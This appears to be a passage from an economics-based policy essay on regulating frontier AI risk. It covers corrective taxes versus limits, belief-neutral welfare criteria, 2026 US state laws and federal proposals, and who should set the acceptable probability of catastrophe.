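Charges also work less well when people notice them to different degrees. In *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents*, Farhi and Gabaix derive the corrective tax for people who react to only part of it. If everyone reacts to a fraction m of the tax, the right tax is the harm divided by m, so someone who reacts to half of the tax needs one set at twice the harm.

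If m varies from person to person, the best single tax is

harm × E[m] / (E[m]² + var[m]),

where E[m] is the average attention and var[m] measures how much people differ. Farhi and Gabaix take their figures from an experiment on American sales taxes, in which shoppers reacted on average to a quarter of the tax but differed widely, with a variance of 0.13. If every shopper had reacted to exactly a quarter, the right tax would have been four times the harm. Because some noticed all of it and would have paid far too much, the best tax is only 1.3 times the harm, which leaves the inattentive ones buying too much.

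A limit on quantity avoids this problem because it binds people whether or not they notice a price, but it treats people with different needs alike. In the model, a limit works better than a tax when people differ a lot in attention and little in their needs. The damage done by an imperfect tax also grows with the square of the harm, so the case for a limit is stronger when the activity is more harmful.

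Farhi and Gabaix model taxes that people overlook, which applies only by analogy to a developer that misjudges a probability, but the analogy supports binding limits. A developer that puts a 20% risk at 0.5% responds to a fortieth of its expected liability. If a court multiplied damages by forty to correct this, a developer that had judged the risk correctly would face forty times the appropriate damages. The frontier developers also make similar products, so a common rule would probably suit most of them about equally well.

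### Acting without settling who is right

A regulator that imposes a limit may be no better than the developers at judging the risk. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, show that it can sometimes act anyway. They tell the story of a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about what is inside a pillow. Joe is 90% sure that the filling is natural, and Bob is 90% sure that it is artificial. The loser will pay the winner $100, but they have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner must then replace it for $50. Each expects to make

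0.9 × ($100 − $50) − 0.1 × $100 = $35,

so both want to bet. Yet the two of them together are certain to lose $50, and an onlooker can see this without knowing anything about pillows.

In the general version of the pillow example, the regulator considers every belief that lies between those of the people involved. For each belief, it adds up how well off everyone would be if that belief were correct. If an option gives a lower total than the alternative under every one of these beliefs, the regulator can reject it without deciding which belief is correct. Brunnermeier and colleagues call such an option belief-neutral inferior. They assume the regulator knows that somebody's judgement is distorted, even if it can't tell whose.

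For anyone with the public's values, building AI is worth (1 − p) − 99p, or 1 − 100p. The beliefs of Developer A and the public range from 0.5% to 20%, so the value of building ranges from +0.5 to −19. Because the sign depends on which belief is used, the criterion doesn't settle whether building is good. It is also inconclusive in a second version of the pillow story, in which Bob thinks the pillow is probably full of poison, so opening it does the public a service if he is right.

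When the criterion gives no answer, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the regulator not to intervene. This is reasonable for financial markets, their main subject, where most losses are bearable and the regulator can step in later. Applied to AI, it would let Developer A expose everyone to what the public considers a 20% risk, based on A's own estimate. Someone who thinks irreversible harm deserves special caution could adopt the opposite default and forbid building until the optimists have made their case. The criterion doesn't justify either default.

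However, it can give a clear answer long before people agree. If evidence ruled out every estimate below 2%, building would be worth −1 at best, and a regulator with the public's values could stop it even if people's estimates still ranged from 2% to 20%. The evidence hasn't yet ruled out such low estimates. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project still had a median estimate of 0.12% after eight weeks of argument, and nobody has shown that they are unreasonable.

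The criterion is more useful for precautions. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe drivers who all know the average accident rate but each expect the accidents to happen to other people, so none of them wears a seat belt. A seat-belt law makes them better off overall if the nuisance of wearing a belt is smaller than the average damage it prevents, and no one has to work out which drivers are wrong about their own risk.

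Suppose, similarly, that four developers agree that their AIs carry an average risk of 5%, but each thinks its own carries only 0.5%. A precaution that removed the risk from one company's AI would cost 0.6. Each company values its own precaution at 0.005 × 99, or about 0.5, and declines. But if the average is 5%, at least one company's risk must be 5% or more, so the expected loss is at least 4.95. Making all four take the precaution costs 2.4, which is worthwhile regardless of which company is the dangerous one. This argument requires developers to agree about the average risk, and Yann LeCun and Dario Amodei, for example, don't. It applies best to companies that all accept the danger but think their rivals are the careless ones.

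Parts of the race resemble the original bet. If two companies each spend heavily on speed because each is sure it will win, at most one of them is right, and whatever one gains at the other's expense adds nothing to the total. A limit on speed avoids that spending and the extra risk, no matter which company would have won. This argument is weaker if speed also brings cures sooner, because that benefit isn't taken from a rival.

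The criterion can't resolve the dispute between the public and Developer B because both put the risk at 20%, which leaves no difference in belief to test. The expected value of building is −19 if the loss is 99 and +0.2 if the loss is 3.

### Which causes the laws and bills address

American states have mostly passed laws that require disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. He writes that Anthropic supported them because it was still unclear what form the risks would take, and because a stricter law might have imposed pointless requirements while missing the real dangers.

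The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

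These laws work by producing evidence, so they mainly address a belief gap. An audit could also stop Developer C if it showed that C's rival was just as careful. None of the three laws would stop Developer B, which can publish an honest account of a 20% risk and carry on. The fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the act covers. The fine applies only to breaking the act's rules, so a company that obeys them pays nothing for the risk it creates.

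In November Amodei outlined federal legislation that would go beyond disclosure, based on five principles described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its release, its internal use or even its training. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would become compulsory. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and further rules would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit could be a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model may help develop the next one.

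The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the strictest of these measures but has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and set up a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

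| Measure | Whom it could stop |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act: published frameworks and incident reports | Developer A, if the reports are alarming enough |
| Illinois SB 315: independent audits | Developer A; Developer C, if its rival proves equally careful |
| Amodei: risk assessments and embedded evaluators | The same as an audit |
| Amodei: testing, with power to block a model | All three, if the regulator's own estimate and threshold are strict enough |
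| Amodei: a wait between models and a limit on the industry's pace | Nobody, but it slows all three |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | All three, within the United States |

Charging developers for the risk they impose is the remedy that acts most directly on a value gap, but the table includes no such charge. Amodei goes no further than defending existing liability. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that companies should pay for harm they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. This would keep the requirement to prove carelessness, which Weil wants to remove. Mowshowitz and Amodei agree that liability is vital but not enough on its own. Amodei also thinks states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one.

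Congress has passed none of this. On September 29 the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Amodei writes that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection is enough to endanger the public. The remedy table supports this view, since Developers A and B would keep building even if everyone else stopped. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings in September as meeting political intransigence in Washington. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects President Trump's administration to veto whatever they pass.

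### Capture, lost benefits and foreign rivals

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that testing and audits have fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb, but that they are impractical for the many small custom models businesses use. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models too, because anyone can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

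Sacks's objection is strong against a law that would require testing every model, but much weaker against one that covers only frontier models. It also doesn't fit all five principles. For example, making companies wait before they use a much more capable model to build the next one would hurt the leader most, because its rivals could catch up in the meantime. Companies could still shape the details in their own favor by choosing the tests or supplying the testers. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Legislators can adopt a company's idea and still write the law themselves.

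Another objection is that the world would lose some of AI's benefits, because a developer that had to pay for all the harm but kept only part of the good would be too cautious. Suppose the public stands to gain 1 if the system works and lose 99 if it fails. A developer that captured a tenth of the gain but bore the full loss would build only at a risk below 0.1 / 99.1, or about 0.1%, although the public would accept 1%. Weil replies that governments should reward the benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of reducing developers' liability. He adds that if developers can make their systems much safer without giving up much of the benefit, liability will mostly push them to do so.

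Delay also leads to deaths, but by the same reasoning as for a year's delay, a 90-day wait saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.19 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should find a reduction of that size easy to believe, while someone who puts it at 0.5% would have to expect the wait to remove nearly two-fifths of the danger.

The objection about foreign rivals is the hardest to answer. Suppose C's rival is abroad and a US ban stops only C. By the earlier arithmetic, the ban leaves the public worse off than if C had built, unless the chance that the foreign company builds falls from 90% to below about 66%.

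Amodei would act on that chance directly, by combining regulation at home with controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He would also block remote access to data centres, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and crack down on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Mowshowitz agrees that the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. It may not be large enough for a long stop, which is why Eli Lifland also wants to negotiate with China. Weil suggests a treaty under which each country would enforce the other's court judgments, though he doubts that it is practical. If these measures slowed a foreign rival without making it less likely to finish, there would be more time for safety research, but the case for a ban on C would still fail.

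### Who should set the threshold

Suppose researchers established that a planned AI carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, and everyone accepted the estimate. Developer B would want to build it, because its threshold is 25%, and the public would refuse, because its threshold is 1%. More research could not settle whose threshold should count.

The proposals now under discussion mostly don't specify how much risk is acceptable. Amodei would let the government block a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", but doesn't say how large a risk that is. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit on capability. Whoever decides what "unacceptable" and "adequate" mean would set the threshold. In Weil's system, juries would partly set it by putting a price on catastrophes that had not happened.

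The one good reason to let developers decide how much risk to accept is that they know more than most people about what AI could achieve. If they expect it to cure Alzheimer's disease, a legislature should hear why. But how many people AI would cure is a factual question, and expertise in answering it doesn't entitle anyone to decide how many lives to risk for the cure. They also keep private gains that the public doesn't share.

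Economists and safety experts can show what a set of values implies, but not which values to adopt. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, for example, the planner's decision can depend on whether extra wealth keeps making people better off without limit. No experiment can establish how good an infinitely rich life would be, or how that compares with human extinction.

The people who would bear the loss have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they can do so without estimating the risk themselves. A legislature could set the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe and leave independent evaluators to judge whether a model meets that limit, much as aviation regulators set a limit and engineers check whether an aircraft meets it. Voters might find it hard to tell 1% from 0.1%, but they could compare 80 million expected deaths with 8 million. The evaluators' estimates would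 still be rough, so the law would also have to specify who must prove what when evaluators disagree.

People differ in how much risk they would accept, so a public limit depends on how their views are combined. For example, three voters might accept risks of catastrophe of up to 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If they vote on each proposed limit, the middle voter decides and the limit is 1%. Another method is to average how bad they think catastrophe would be. If each voter gains 1 when catastrophe is avoided, their thresholds imply losses of 999, 99 and 9 when it happens. The average loss is 369, which lowers the limit to 0.27%. Averaging gives more weight to the voter who dreads catastrophe most. Some people would call that fair because it reflects how strongly people feel, while others would object that it lets a small minority block what most people want.

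A national vote would also leave out most of the people at risk. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if Congress legislated a 1% limit, it would decide for billions of people who can't vote in US elections. Those people would at least know the limit, and their governments could press for a stricter one, which is hardly possible while Developer B keeps its 25% threshold secret.
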